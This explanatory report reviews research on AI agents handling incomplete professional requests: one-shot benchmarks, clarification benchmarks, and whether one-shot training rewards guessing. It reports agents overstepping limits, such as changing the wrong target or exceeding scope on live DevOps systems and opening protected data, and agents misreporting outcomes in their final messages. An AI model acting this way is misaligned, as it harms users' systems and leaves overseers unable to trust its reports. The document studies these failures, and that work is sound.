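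A colleague in the building could ask the clinician about the forehead and get an answer in a minute, but the agent has to write its advice without that answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote in its reasoning that facial weakness with neck pain could have a vascular cause. It then wrote, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and judged it reasonable to start the prednisone and discharge the patient. The rubric requires the agent to challenge the diagnosis, withhold the prednisone and recommend an urgent transfer to an emergency department that can treat strokes. A Grok model given the same chart pointed out the incomplete examination and recommended holding the discharge.

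The Grok attempt suggests that the chart contained enough information to reach safe advice, as the solvability review was meant to ensure. GPT-5.6 Sol's mistake was therefore mainly one of judgement. It identified the danger but deferred to the clinician, and it might have done the same if the clinician had been available to answer questions. We can't tell from one attempt in which the preamble prohibited questions.

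Surge AI reports a milder case from the tax tasks, in which a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. Either date would let her exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax, but she could lose this exclusion if the sale slips past August 2027. GPT-6 Astra did not mention the deadline in any of five attempts, while Claude Opus mentioned it in all five. A human adviser who forgot the deadline might still have been reminded of it in conversation, for instance if Anna had remarked that buyers were scarce.

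There are practical reasons for not letting the agent ask questions. Thirty configurations making five attempts at each of 130 tasks come to 19,500 attempts, and each may last up to six hours. Someone who knows the case would have to be available throughout. That person would also have to give every model the same answers, or one model might do better because it received more information. Finley and colleagues don't discuss these reasons, which would apply to any benchmark of this size.

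### Using the same format for training

The clearest published example of training in this format also comes from Surge AI. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated company that sells computer parts online. The agent works in customer support and has 23 tools for searching and changing more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. The team trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 tasks from the simulation and held back another 150 to test it.

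For each task, the model made 16 rollouts, each in its own copy of the company's systems. Each rollout ended when the model gave a final response, which a second language model checked against the rubric. The reward was the share of criteria that the response met, so a response that met nine out of 12 earned 0.75. The training algorithm compared the 16 rollouts and made the better ones more likely. After one pass through the tasks, the share of test tasks on which the model met every criterion rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. Its scores also improved on outside benchmarks, including one consisting of customer service conversations.

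Experts wrote these tasks for an invented company, so they are not strictly converted tasks. Mehta and colleagues mention simulated customers when they introduce the environment, but in their account of the training the model exchanges messages only with its tools. Even customer support, which is largely talking to people, can therefore become a one-shot task in training. One task they describe is to write to a customer about a delayed or pending shipment. The trained model learned to include the carrier, the expected delivery window and the next steps, but it got no reply from the customer.

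The time people need to reply is a bigger obstacle in training than in testing. A thousand tasks with 16 rollouts each make 16,000 rollouts. If the model asked one question per rollout and a person took two minutes to answer each, the answers would take more than 500 hours. They would also have to be consistent across the 16 rollouts of each task, because the algorithm would otherwise reward some rollouts for having received a more helpful reply.

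There is less evidence about closed laboratories. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval, but has not described the training tasks or said whether they were one-shot. Surge AI, which sells such material, reports in a one-line summary that training Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a set of professional document tasks improved its GDPval results. The summary does not describe the tasks' format. Mehta and colleagues write that their environment was developed for training and evaluating frontier models, but do not name a laboratory that used it.

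DAYJOB's tasks would need little adaptation for training, because each attempt already ends in a reward between 0 and 1, but Finley and colleagues ask developers not to train on the public ones. Given how little adaptation is needed, and the demand for training material that Barber and Denain found among suppliers, the leading laboratories very likely train on some one-shot professional tasks, though how large a part these play in training is unknown.

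## How much worse is the work when the request is incomplete?

Agents do worse work when the request is incomplete. Their scores tend to drop a little if the missing information is somewhere in the files, and a lot if only the client has it. To measure the drop, researchers give an agent the same task with a full request and with an incomplete one, then grade both results against the full request. Everything else stays the same, so the difference in scores comes from the missing information.

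In a GDPval experiment, GPT-5 did worse when it was given shortened requests. Professionals graded the deliverables, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that the model had particular trouble working out the context. The experiment used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates against human work can't be compared with GDPval's main results.

The experiment also tested only one model, GPT-5, and removed several kinds of detail at once, so it doesn't show how much each omission contributed to the decline. GPT-5 could have found out where the data was by opening the files, but it could not have found out how a supervisor wanted the report formatted unless the instructions were in one of them.

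### Missing goals, context and constraints

*AM-Bench* adapts 48 computer tasks, such as scheduling a meeting across time zones or setting the permissions on a folder, from two existing benchmarks. Each task has a full request and six incomplete versions. In each incomplete version, just one of the goal, the context or the constraints is ambiguous or missing. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the incomplete versions and the researchers reviewed them.

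They then ran five models in each of four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), with three attempts per request, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent completed the intended task and met every constraint in the full request, including any that the incomplete request left out.

| What the request lacked | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
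|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Clear goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Any goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Clear context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Key context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Clear constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Any stated constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Without a clear goal, agents mostly failed to produce the intended result. In one task, the full request asks for the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version says "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file", and the version with no goal only says where the file is. An agent could write a good paragraph about the file and still fail because it left out the line count.

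When context was missing or ambiguous, agents produced worse work and used 62% more tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, than with the full request. In a sales-report task, for example, the full request specifies which source is authoritative, while the less complete versions leave the agent to work this out from the available sources. Comparing sources probably accounts for some of the extra tokens. Each run was also limited to 300 seconds, so some agents may have run out of time while looking.

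The effect of missing constraints is harder to notice if you check only the finished work. Agents given a request without the constraints completed the task about as often as with the full request, but every run that completed it broke a rule.

However, the 0% probably exaggerates the problem. In the meeting task, the full request prohibits access to protected profiles and validation packets. The version without constraints drops this prohibition, removes the warnings from the restricted tools' descriptions, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opened the protected material was doing what the request suggested. The result shows that agents can't follow rules they haven't been told, but it doesn't measure how often they would break an unstated rule without such encouragement.

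Scores for requests with no goal are low partly because some agents stopped to ask what the user wanted, nobody answered, and the run counted as incomplete. To estimate how much an answer might have helped, the researchers replaced each of these runs' results with the average result for the same model and harness on the full version of the task. Success with no goal then rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, still less than half the rate with full requests. With no stated constraints, it rose only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked. These estimates are probably optimistic, since they assume that one reply would have supplied everything missing.

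Incomplete requests also changed which models did best. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full requests, but came fourth and fifth of the five models on average across the six conditions with incomplete requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro came last with full requests but first when the goal was missing. Five models are too few to establish a general pattern, but these results are a reason not to choose an agent for incomplete requests by its score on complete ones.

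### Well-sourced answers to a different question

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* made the same kind of comparison for research reports. Its researchers took questions from three existing benchmarks and removed the scope, replaced technical terms with generic ones, removed the user's preferences, or did all three. They tested GPT-5.4 with search tools and two smaller models trained for research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each answer on how well it met the needs stated in the complete question.

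Removing all three kinds of detail lowered average scores by 60–65% on ResearchQA, the largest benchmark, by 40–45% on DeepResearch Bench and by 26–53% on ScholarQA-Bench. On ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification instead of answering in 18.1% of these cases. If the judge scored those replies like any other answer, they would account for part of GPT-5.4's decline.

Removing one kind of detail was often enough to lower the score. Removing the scope and replacing the technical terms each caused a statistically significant drop in seven of nine comparisons (three agents on three benchmarks). Removing preferences did so in only four, and the drops were generally smaller.

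This is weak evidence that preferences matter less in professional work. Few of the original questions stated any, so only 150 versions had preferences removed, compared with 477 that had the scope removed, and small effects are harder to detect in a smaller sample. A grader also penalizes an unmet preference only if the criteria include it. A client who wanted one page and received 20 might object more strongly than a grader that mainly checks whether the content is there.

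One question was about using nebulised tranexamic acid, an inhaled drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. When the researchers removed the reference to surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another was about how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. When they removed "moderate-to-severe", the score stayed at 1.0 because the answer discussed severe cases anyway.

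Checking an answer's citations would not reveal that it had missed the point. When the question was complete, 70.9% of the documents GPT-5.4 cited supported the claims they accompanied, compared with 68.8% when all three kinds of detail were missing, a difference that was not statistically significant. A user who checked the citations in the tranexamic acid report might find that they supported its claims and still have a report about the wrong patients.

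When questions were incomplete, the agents used more search terms that had appeared neither in the question nor in anything they had read so far. The researchers infer that the agents were filling the gaps from what they had learned in training. In three of the four conditions, scores fell further for agents that stated their assumptions before answering than for agents that showed no sign of noticing a gap. The agents may have noticed the gaps that were hardest to fill, so this doesn't show that stating assumptions makes an answer worse.

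### Changing the wrong thing

A client can throw away a bad report, but some agents act directly on working systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied incomplete instructions in DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. It used 69 families of tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool feature.

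Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, which combine four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about its target, and two levels of potential damage. The researchers gave the resulting 2,208 instructions to five combinations of model and coding tool, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4. The agents could run commands without approval. A program then compared the system before and after to see whether the agent had changed the right thing and nothing else.

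The clarity of the target mattered most. When the instruction identified the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct by this test. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were correct, and the agent changed something it shouldn't have in 75.1%. Making the intended action less clear reduced the correct share less, from 50.9% to 29.4%.

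Agents became only somewhat more cautious as the target became less clear, acting in 70.9% of runs with the clearest targets and 59.5% with the vaguest. The potential damage made little difference. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and 64.0% when it could have affected a shared or production system.

Ji and colleagues report that in runs where the agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary 55.8–67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. As a share of all runs, the range was 27.0–46.3%. Neither range predicts how often accidents would happen at work, because the tests removed the approval step that many companies would keep and used fairly small models, apart from DeepSeek V4.

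The consequences of a wrong guess depended on what the agent was working on. On two groups of tasks involving live systems, agents exceeded the scope of the request in 59.8% and 77.2% of runs. The rate was no higher than 37.6% in the other groups. Deleting the wrong build folder damages one folder, but changing a shared traffic rule may affect every service that uses it.

### What an agent can find out for itself

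The relative harm of different omissions varies between experiments. In the DevOps study, an unclear target did more harm than an unclear action. In *AM-Bench*, ambiguous goals and ambiguous context, which includes the target, did about equal harm. The results may differ because the same omission can be harmless in one environment and impossible to repair in another.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete the old branch. If the project has only one old branch, the agent can find it with a single command, but if there are four, that command won't show which one the developer meant. More searching will help only if somebody recorded the answer, for example in a note saying that one branch has been replaced.

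Similarly, in the valuation example, the analyst can find the company's debts in the accounts even if the request doesn't mention them, but the accounts don't show whether the client wants to value the whole company or the retiring partner's stake. If the folder also contained an email about the planned buy-out, the analyst could work that out too. DAYJOB's tasks are meant to work in roughly this way.

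Better wording can't supply a missing fact. Some programs automatically rewrite a prompt and keep the versions that produce better results. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found that using these programs on underspecified queries did not close the gap to fully specified ones, as one would expect if the queries lacked information and were not just badly phrased.

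Missing constraints are a particular problem because the agent may have no reason to look for them. A missing deliverable or an unclear target can prevent the agent from finishing, but it can often finish without knowing about an unstated rule. In *FDE-Gym* (2026), a benchmark with simulated stakeholders, three leading models scored 0.73–0.82 when given the constraints. Withholding the constraints lowered their scores by an average of 0.28, while making the request vague and then misdirected lowered them by only another 0.04.

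An average loss can also hide how unevenly the harm falls. Suppose a valuation scores 0.8 if the agent reads the request correctly and 0.2 if it doesn't, and the agent always values the whole company. If 60 per cent of clients want that, its average score is 0.56, which is 0.24 less than it would earn with a full request. Those clients lose nothing, while the other 40 per cent each lose 0.6 because they receive a valuation of the wrong thing.

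### Are the shortened requests artificial?

A sceptic could say that these experiments are rigged, because the researchers delete something the grader will check and then report that the agent failed the check. Someone who asked for "a suitable summary" could hardly complain about receiving a paragraph instead of a line count. In another example, *LHAW* removed the colour code #87CEEB, a light blue, from a spreadsheet task. An agent cannot guess that exact shade, but few clients would mind a slightly different one.

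This objection is correct that the size of the losses depends heavily on what the researchers choose to delete. None of the percentages above estimates how much quality real clients lose by writing short requests. But the objection doesn't account for the differences between omissions, or for the finding that agents kept acting when they had little basis for choosing a target.

Some evidence also suggests that the thinner requests resemble real ones. The deep research study based its three kinds of omission on the conversations of three junior researchers who used DR Tulu for two weeks. It tested its rewriting method by applying it to these users' final questions and asking GPT-4o to tell the results from the users' own first attempts. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one test and 54% in another, where guessing would give 50%. The tests cover only style and only three people, and GPT-4o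 may be bad at telling the two apart.

Real requests can be this incomplete too. Many of the problem reports in SWE-bench, which nobody had shortened for an experiment, allowed several valid interpretations, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

The more serious limitation is that real clients usually send short requests to people who already know something about them. The engineering company's regular analyst might have heard about the retirement months earlier and understood the client's one sentence immediately. An agent given only the sentence and the folder has neither this history nor the chance to ask. None of the four main experiments gave the incomplete requests to human professionals, with or without that background, so we don't know how much of the loss an experienced person would have avoided.

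## Do AI agents ask when they could?

AI agents sometimes ask questions when a request is incomplete, but how often depends heavily on the model and the task. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a question in 79% of attempts at incomplete office tasks and 11% of attempts at incomplete coding tasks. Agents' questions are often about something the user has already said.

Clarification benchmarks measure whether agents ask for missing information. The agent gets an incomplete request and can question a simulated user, usually a second language model given the missing information. An agent can do badly because it doesn't detect that something is missing, because it detects this but guesses anyway, or because it asks the wrong question. These failures need different remedies, but a final score alone doesn't show which one occurred.

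### How a clarification benchmark works

Clarification benchmarks add a third condition to the usual comparison of a full request with an incomplete one. In it, the agent gets the incomplete request but can question a simulated user who has the missing information. The gain in score over the incomplete request alone shows how much of the loss the agent recovers by asking.

*LHAW*, which the data company Scale AI released in February 2026, contains 285 incomplete requests made from tasks in three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany tests office work in a simulated software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could do when given the full request, because agents might otherwise fail simply because the task was too hard. On MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, each of three reference models had to solve the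 task at least once in three attempts. Full success on TheAgentCompany was so rare that the researchers accepted tasks on which agents passed at least half of the intermediate checks on average.

A language model then listed the pieces of information in each request and gave each piece two scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality measures how badly the task would go if the agent used the wrong value, and guessability measures how easily the agent could recover the right one. A piece's priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). If the user requires a particular name for the output file, only the user can supply it, so its priority is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The name of an input file may matter as much, but the agent might find it by listing the folder, so its priority is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

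The researchers deleted one or two pieces from each request. In a payroll task, for example, the full request is to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, and to put them in a spreadsheet with columns for "Name" and "Total Earnings". The incomplete version leaves out the instruction to calculate anything. A careful agent is supposed to ask what calculation the user wants, though the "Total Earnings" heading largely reveals the answer.

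A gap that looks serious may therefore do no harm, so the researchers ran agents on every incomplete request and classified the gaps by the results. They call a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if at least one succeeded but the attempts ended differently, and benign if the agent reliably reached the same successful result. They discarded requests that had turned into different but complete tasks. For instance, deleting the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request for all users.

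The final set has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign gaps. The researchers chose these proportions, so they don't show how often gaps matter in real requests. The classes also depend on which agents did the sorting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical coding tasks with nobody to ask, although these tasks are supposed to be impossible without the missing information.

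In the condition with a user, the agent gets a tool for sending questions. The simulated user has the original request and a record of what the researchers removed. It answers only questions about the removed pieces and tells the agent to use its best judgement on everything else.

### How often agents asked and how much it helped

The table shows how often each model asked at least one question. It also shows how many percentage points having the user available added to the share of requests the model solved at least once in three attempts.

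| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | asked in 97%, gained 32.0 | asked in 87%, gained 6.5 | asked in 81%, gained 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | asked in 73%, gained 31.0 | asked in 48%, gained 7.1 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | asked in 73%, gained 32.0 | asked in 79%, gained 5.9 | asked in 11%, gained 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | asked in 63%, gained 26.0 | asked in 18%, gained 4.8 | asked in 12%, gained 4.0 |
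| Gemini 3 Flash | asked in 50%, gained 21.0 | asked in 32%, gained 4.2 | asked in 0%, lost 1.0 |

On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of tasks with the full request, 47% with the incomplete request, and 78% with the incomplete request when it could ask questions. Most of the improvement came, as it should, on outcome-critical gaps, where its success rate rose from 14% to 70%. On benign gaps it rose from 90% to 100%. A perfect agent would ask in fewer than 100% of attempts, because it could work out the benign cases for itself.

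The models differed most clearly on the coding tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 69% without help and 91% when it could ask questions, slightly above its 88% on the original tasks. On the outcome-critical tasks, it rose from 0% to 71%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less to gain because it solved 79% without help, but it still failed about half of the outcome-critical tasks and rarely used the tool for asking questions, which might have helped.

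On the office tasks, agents gained little even when they asked often. These tasks were hard even with the full request, and the models solved only 54–69% of them. An answer can supply a missing detail, such as a file name, but the agent still has to complete the work, such as calculating payroll.

Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on SWE-Bench Pro, yet the average share of checks it passed rose by 7 points when it had the tool for asking them. Answers can't have caused that rise, so a similar gain elsewhere is weak evidence that asking helped.

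### Not noticing, guessing and asking badly

Suppose an agent gets the engineering company's request for a valuation and can write to the client, who wants the retiring partner's stake valued. The agent can still produce the wrong valuation in three ways. It can miss the gap by never considering that she might mean the stake. It can notice the gap and guess, writing in its reasoning that she could mean either the stake or the whole company and then valuing the whole company. Or it can ask badly, for example by asking only whether she would like the figures in thousands.

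When an agent doesn't ask for missing information, its silence doesn't show whether it overlooked the gap or noticed it and guessed. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made the gap almost impossible to miss by stopping agents partway through tasks in three simulated environments and replacing the task description with "xxxx". The agents could still see their earlier actions, the current situation and the available actions. The prompt included an instruction to write out an analysis before responding and explicit permission to ask for clarification.

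When the task was missing, GPT-5.6 Sol took another action without asking in 81.3% of responses in ALFWorld (household chores), 36.7% in ScienceWorld (simple experiments), and 94.6% in WebShop, where the next action may be to buy the product on the screen. The four other models often did the same. In some responses, the agent wrote that the task was missing and acted anyway, so at least some of these failures were guesses. When the agent didn't mention the missing task in its written analysis, it may have overlooked it, or it may have noticed without writing that down.

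Agents were most likely to continue when the next step seemed obvious. For example, if an agent in ALFWorld has picked up a book and walked to a shelf, it will probably put the book on the shelf. In such situations, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object, a destination or a procedure.

Continuing is sometimes reasonable, because the earlier actions are evidence of what the user wanted. Users also don't send real requests that read "xxxx", so these rates don't predict how often agents would continue after an ordinary vague email. But the experiment does show that an agent may not ask even when information is obviously missing and it has permission to ask.

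Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tried to separate the failures by looking at what agents did before they answered. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 search questions, mostly written in Chinese, with 463 ambiguous points. Each question is a chain of smaller ones. For one question, the agent must first identify an award-winning game by Pathea Games, then find the publisher of that game's predecessor, and so on. The original question named the award, but the rewritten one says only that the game "won an award", which fits both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. If the agent asks, the simulated user says which award it was.

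An agent that picks the wrong game can still find a publisher and carry on, and nothing in the later steps reveals the mistake. This may be why agents missed ambiguities like this one more often than factual errors. Another question used an invented nickname for the Netherlands, "Land of Hajimi", in place of "Land of Windmills". A search for the invented nickname finds no country, so the agent has a reason to suspect the request.

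In DiscoBench's main "detection" score, an agent gets credit at an ambiguous point only if it asks the right question there. An agent that noticed two possible games and silently chose one therefore gets the same mark as one that noticed nothing. To help tell these cases apart, Tao and colleagues also sorted agents' behaviour by how much they searched, using 146 ambiguous points that nine models had all reached.

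Agents that searched and then asked got past the point 93.4% of the time on average. Those that guessed succeeded 56.5% of the time after at most three searches and 51.9% after more than three. Tao and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps searching has often already found several candidates, so it fails because it doesn't ask, not because it missed the ambiguity. This is plausible, but agents also search longer when a question is hard, which could explain both the extra searches and the slightly lower success rate.

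At these points, Claude Opus 4.7 asked 31.5% of the time, guessed after a few searches 41.1% of the time, and guessed after a longer search 27.4% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 59.6% of the time. Nearly all the models searched before asking, which seems sensible, since a search may make the question unnecessary.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes a more direct approach and tests the stages separately. It uses incomplete versions of the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, the set from which OpenAI had tried to remove vague reports. It tests whether agents can detect that a problem is underspecified, ask targeted questions about it, and use the answers. In the best case, interaction improved performance on incomplete problems by 74% over working alone. The models tested are now well behind the leading ones, but testing each stage separately can reveal, for example,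 that an agent recognises vague requests but asks useless questions.

### What agents ask about

Researchers choose which details to leave out of the tasks in *LHAW* and DiscoBench. In *PersonaCUABench*, the omissions arise when a language model playing one of 44 invented people rewrites a task in that person's words. For example, an older person with little technical experience may leave out a website's name, while an expert may add a condition. The agent sees only the rewritten request and can ask the simulated person up to five questions. *PersonaCUABench* tests nine models on 74 tasks. About half involve finding information, and about half involve taking an action, such as sending an email.

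On the information tasks, where most of the omissions were, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs with rewritten requests and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did. These percentages include runs in which the request left nothing out, so they understate how often agents asked when something was missing.

GPT-6 Astra also asked in 21.1% of its 38 information runs with the original, complete requests. The sample is small, but the similarity of the two rates suggests that omissions from the request had little effect on whether it asked.

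The nine models asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% were about one the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Questions about stated requirements may still have been useful, since they may include requests for confirmation from users who wanted to review an action first.

The models that asked the most questions did not necessarily ask the most useful ones. GPT-6 Astra asked 158 questions, and 15% of them concerned an omitted requirement. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked 65, and 42% of them concerned one. Each model therefore asked roughly 25 questions about real omissions, but DeepSeek's users had far fewer other questions to answer.

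Agents' questions were much better aimed in DiscoBench. When they asked, they asked about the right thing 79–95% of the time, depending on the model. The benchmarks count questions differently, but the type of missing information probably explains more of the difference. An agent that has just found two award-winning games knows what to ask, but there may be no sign of an omitted requirement in the request or the search results.

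Some of the details that simulated users leave out in *PersonaCUABench* may not warrant a question. The original instruction for one health task named three businesses, but the simulated user asked only for a gym nearby. The agent found a different gym, which met the user's request but failed every item the grader checked. A real assistant would have no reason to ask about businesses the user hadn't mentioned.

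*LHAW* used a language model as a judge to find faults in agents' questions. The judge flagged the quality of the questions in 97% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked something, mostly because the agent had grouped several questions together. Some clients might not mind this, since they can answer everything in one reply. More seriously, the judge flagged questions as poorly targeted in 35–47% of such attempts, depending on the model. It found unnecessary questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's attempts, compared with 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

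Asking a good question doesn't improve the work if the agent ignores the answer. This was a minor problem in DiscoBench, where 92.0% of Claude Opus 4.7's questions were about the right thing, and 88.3% were both about the right thing and followed by a correct answer at that step. The problem was much worse on the longer tasks in PersonaCUABench. When agents on information tasks asked about an omitted requirement, they went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases. With the original requests, which included those requirements, agents met them 61% of the time.

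Some failures came from the simulated users rather than the agents. In 78% of their answers, the simulated users added details that weren't in the task, and in 9% they contradicted it. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026. The website only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed. When given the original request, the agent completed the task without asking.

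But agents can also fail to use information they have. Liu and colleagues describe a small model, Qwen3-8B, trained on recorded examples of household tasks. It correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as the agent in the recording had done. A clarifying question would not have helped, because the model already had the answer.

### What happens when the prompt tells agents to ask

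DiscoBench's standard prompt doesn't mention ambiguity. A second version adds a warning that the question may be ambiguous and an instruction to ask when necessary. The detection score combines how many of the ambiguous points an agent correctly asked about with how many of its questions were warranted, so an agent can't raise it just by asking all the time. Across ten models, the second version raised the average detection score from 45.3% to 64.9%, but average final accuracy rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

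The warning recovered only part of the accuracy lost to ambiguity. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.8% to 53.1%, but it scored 81.0% when the researchers removed the ambiguity. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 35.5% to 38.9%, compared with 74.4% on unambiguous questions. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as often after the warning but got slightly fewer final answers right. These questions can have up to three ambiguous points, and missing one can make the final answer wrong.

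Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task with the standard prompt, or about 15 in the whole benchmark, and 0.42 with the warning. More than 90% of its questions were about the right thing in both conditions, so it could evidently ask good questions but seldom did without the warning. The warning might have made it look harder for gaps or made it more likely to ask about gaps it had already noticed. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

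How often an agent asks also depends on what the prompt says about the user. With the standard *LHAW* prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions over 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas. It asked 266 when told that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure.

Having a user available improved the average share of checks passed by 23.3 points with the standard prompt, 25.6 with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one. The 80 extra questions to the waiting user therefore added about two points, which could be chance, while asking the busy user 62 fewer reduced the gain by nearly seven. The agent also asked more selectively than these totals show, averaging 0.99 questions per attempt on outcome-critical gaps with a waiting user and 0.22 on benign gaps with a busy one.

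*PersonaCUABench* went further and required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, which rules out a lack of questions as the cause of any remaining failures. The model had previously asked in 38% of its runs with rewritten requests. Under the rule it asked in all of them, but average task completion went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference small enough to be chance.

These results don't show that asking is useless, for two reasons. First, across all nine models, only 17.1% of the runs that scored lower than with the original, complete request lost points purely because of requirements the user hadn't mentioned, so even perfect questions could have recovered only part of the loss. In most of the others, the agent had the requirement and acted on it, but still got something wrong. Second, the simulated users invented details that caused some failures. On action tasks with the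 original, complete requests, the compulsory question lowered completion from 0.583 to 0.472. In the five runs that went from success to failure, the simulated user had answered with a new condition, such as confirming by message before hiring someone, and the agent obeyed it and left the task unfinished.

This experiment therefore tests a rule that makes an agent ask a question whether or not it has a useful one. The rule does not replace the ability to tell which requests need a question.

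### Are newer models better at asking?

In *PersonaCUABench*, OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent flagship models asked most often. On action tasks with rewritten requests, GPT-6 Astra asked in 53.5% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 49.3%, more than any of the other seven models. These two were also the least likely to misreport the outcome when a run lost points. In such runs on information tasks, GPT-6 Astra's final message was inconsistent with what had happened 12% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the agent didn't consult the user, an accurate report still gives them a chance to spot the wrong assumption.

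The models that asked more questions had no clear advantage in the work. Grok 4.6 asked in only 1.3% of information runs and 2.8% of action runs, yet its task completion fell the least of the nine models when simulated people rewrote the requests. It fell by 28%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Astra. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor guide to how well it will serve a vague client, at least when the simulated client's answers are this unreliable.

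Progress is also uneven across tasks and developers. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol asked about the missing task in 63.3% of ScienceWorld responses but only 5.4% of WebShop responses. The small Qwen3-8B asked in 3.5% of ScienceWorld responses. Qwen3.5-Plus asked barely more often than the older Qwen3-32B, with rates of 10.7% and 8.1% in ALFWorld, 6.1% each in ScienceWorld, and 0.4% and zero in WebShop.

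## Does training on one-shot tasks teach models to guess?

Training on one-shot tasks probably teaches models to guess to some extent, but nobody seems to have tested this directly on professional work. When researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on maths problems that all had answers, the models became much less likely to say "I don't know" to problems that had none. But saying "I don't know" is different from asking a client a question, and no published experiment appears to have counted how often a model asks questions before and after training on one-shot tasks made from such work.

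The suspicion comes from simple arithmetic: in a one-shot task, a guess sometimes earns the reward and a question never does.

### What a question earns when nobody replies

Suppose 60% of clients who request "a valuation of the company" mean the whole company and 40% mean the retiring partner's stake. The grader gives 1 for a correct valuation of what the particular client meant and 0 for anything else. A model that always values the whole company earns 0.6 on average, and one that always values the stake earns 0.4. A model that asks which the client means earns 0, because nobody answers and it hands in no valuation. In DAYJOB, a reply containing only a question would end the attempt.

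Partial credit makes guessing even safer. If only 10 of a rubric's 50 criteria depend on how the model interprets the request, and the model meets the other 40, a correct guess scores 1 and a wrong one scores 40/50, or 0.8. With a 60% chance of guessing correctly, the average score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. Asking the client a question still scores 0, because an unanswered email meets none of the criteria. A client who received the wrong valuation might find the whole memo useless, but the grader deducts only a fifth of the marks.

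However, a silent guess isn't always the best response. The model could value both the company and the stake, and that memo would earn full marks if the grader gives credit for the right figure wherever it appears. The model could also state its assumption at the top without losing marks, which would let a real client notice a mistake. Training favours whatever the grader accepts without a reply from the client, so a carefully written rubric could teach a model to be open about its assumptions, but not that clients sometimes answer questions.

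The calculation also assumes that neither the request nor the folder settles the question. Builders try to make sure that one of them does, and when they succeed, the task rewards the good habit of reading the files properly. Complete tasks raise a different concern, because a model trained only on complete requests may come to treat every request as complete.

### How questions become rarer during training

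Let q be the probability that the model asks the client instead of guessing. With all-or-nothing grading, its average reward is 0.6(1 − q), which is highest when it never asks. In the simplest case, a single adjustable number, the log-odds of asking, determines q, and each update lowers that number in proportion to 0.6 · q(1 − q). This quantity is 0.15 when the model asks half the time and about 0.006 when it asks once in a hundred attempts, so questions become rarer quickly at first and then more slowly.

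*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

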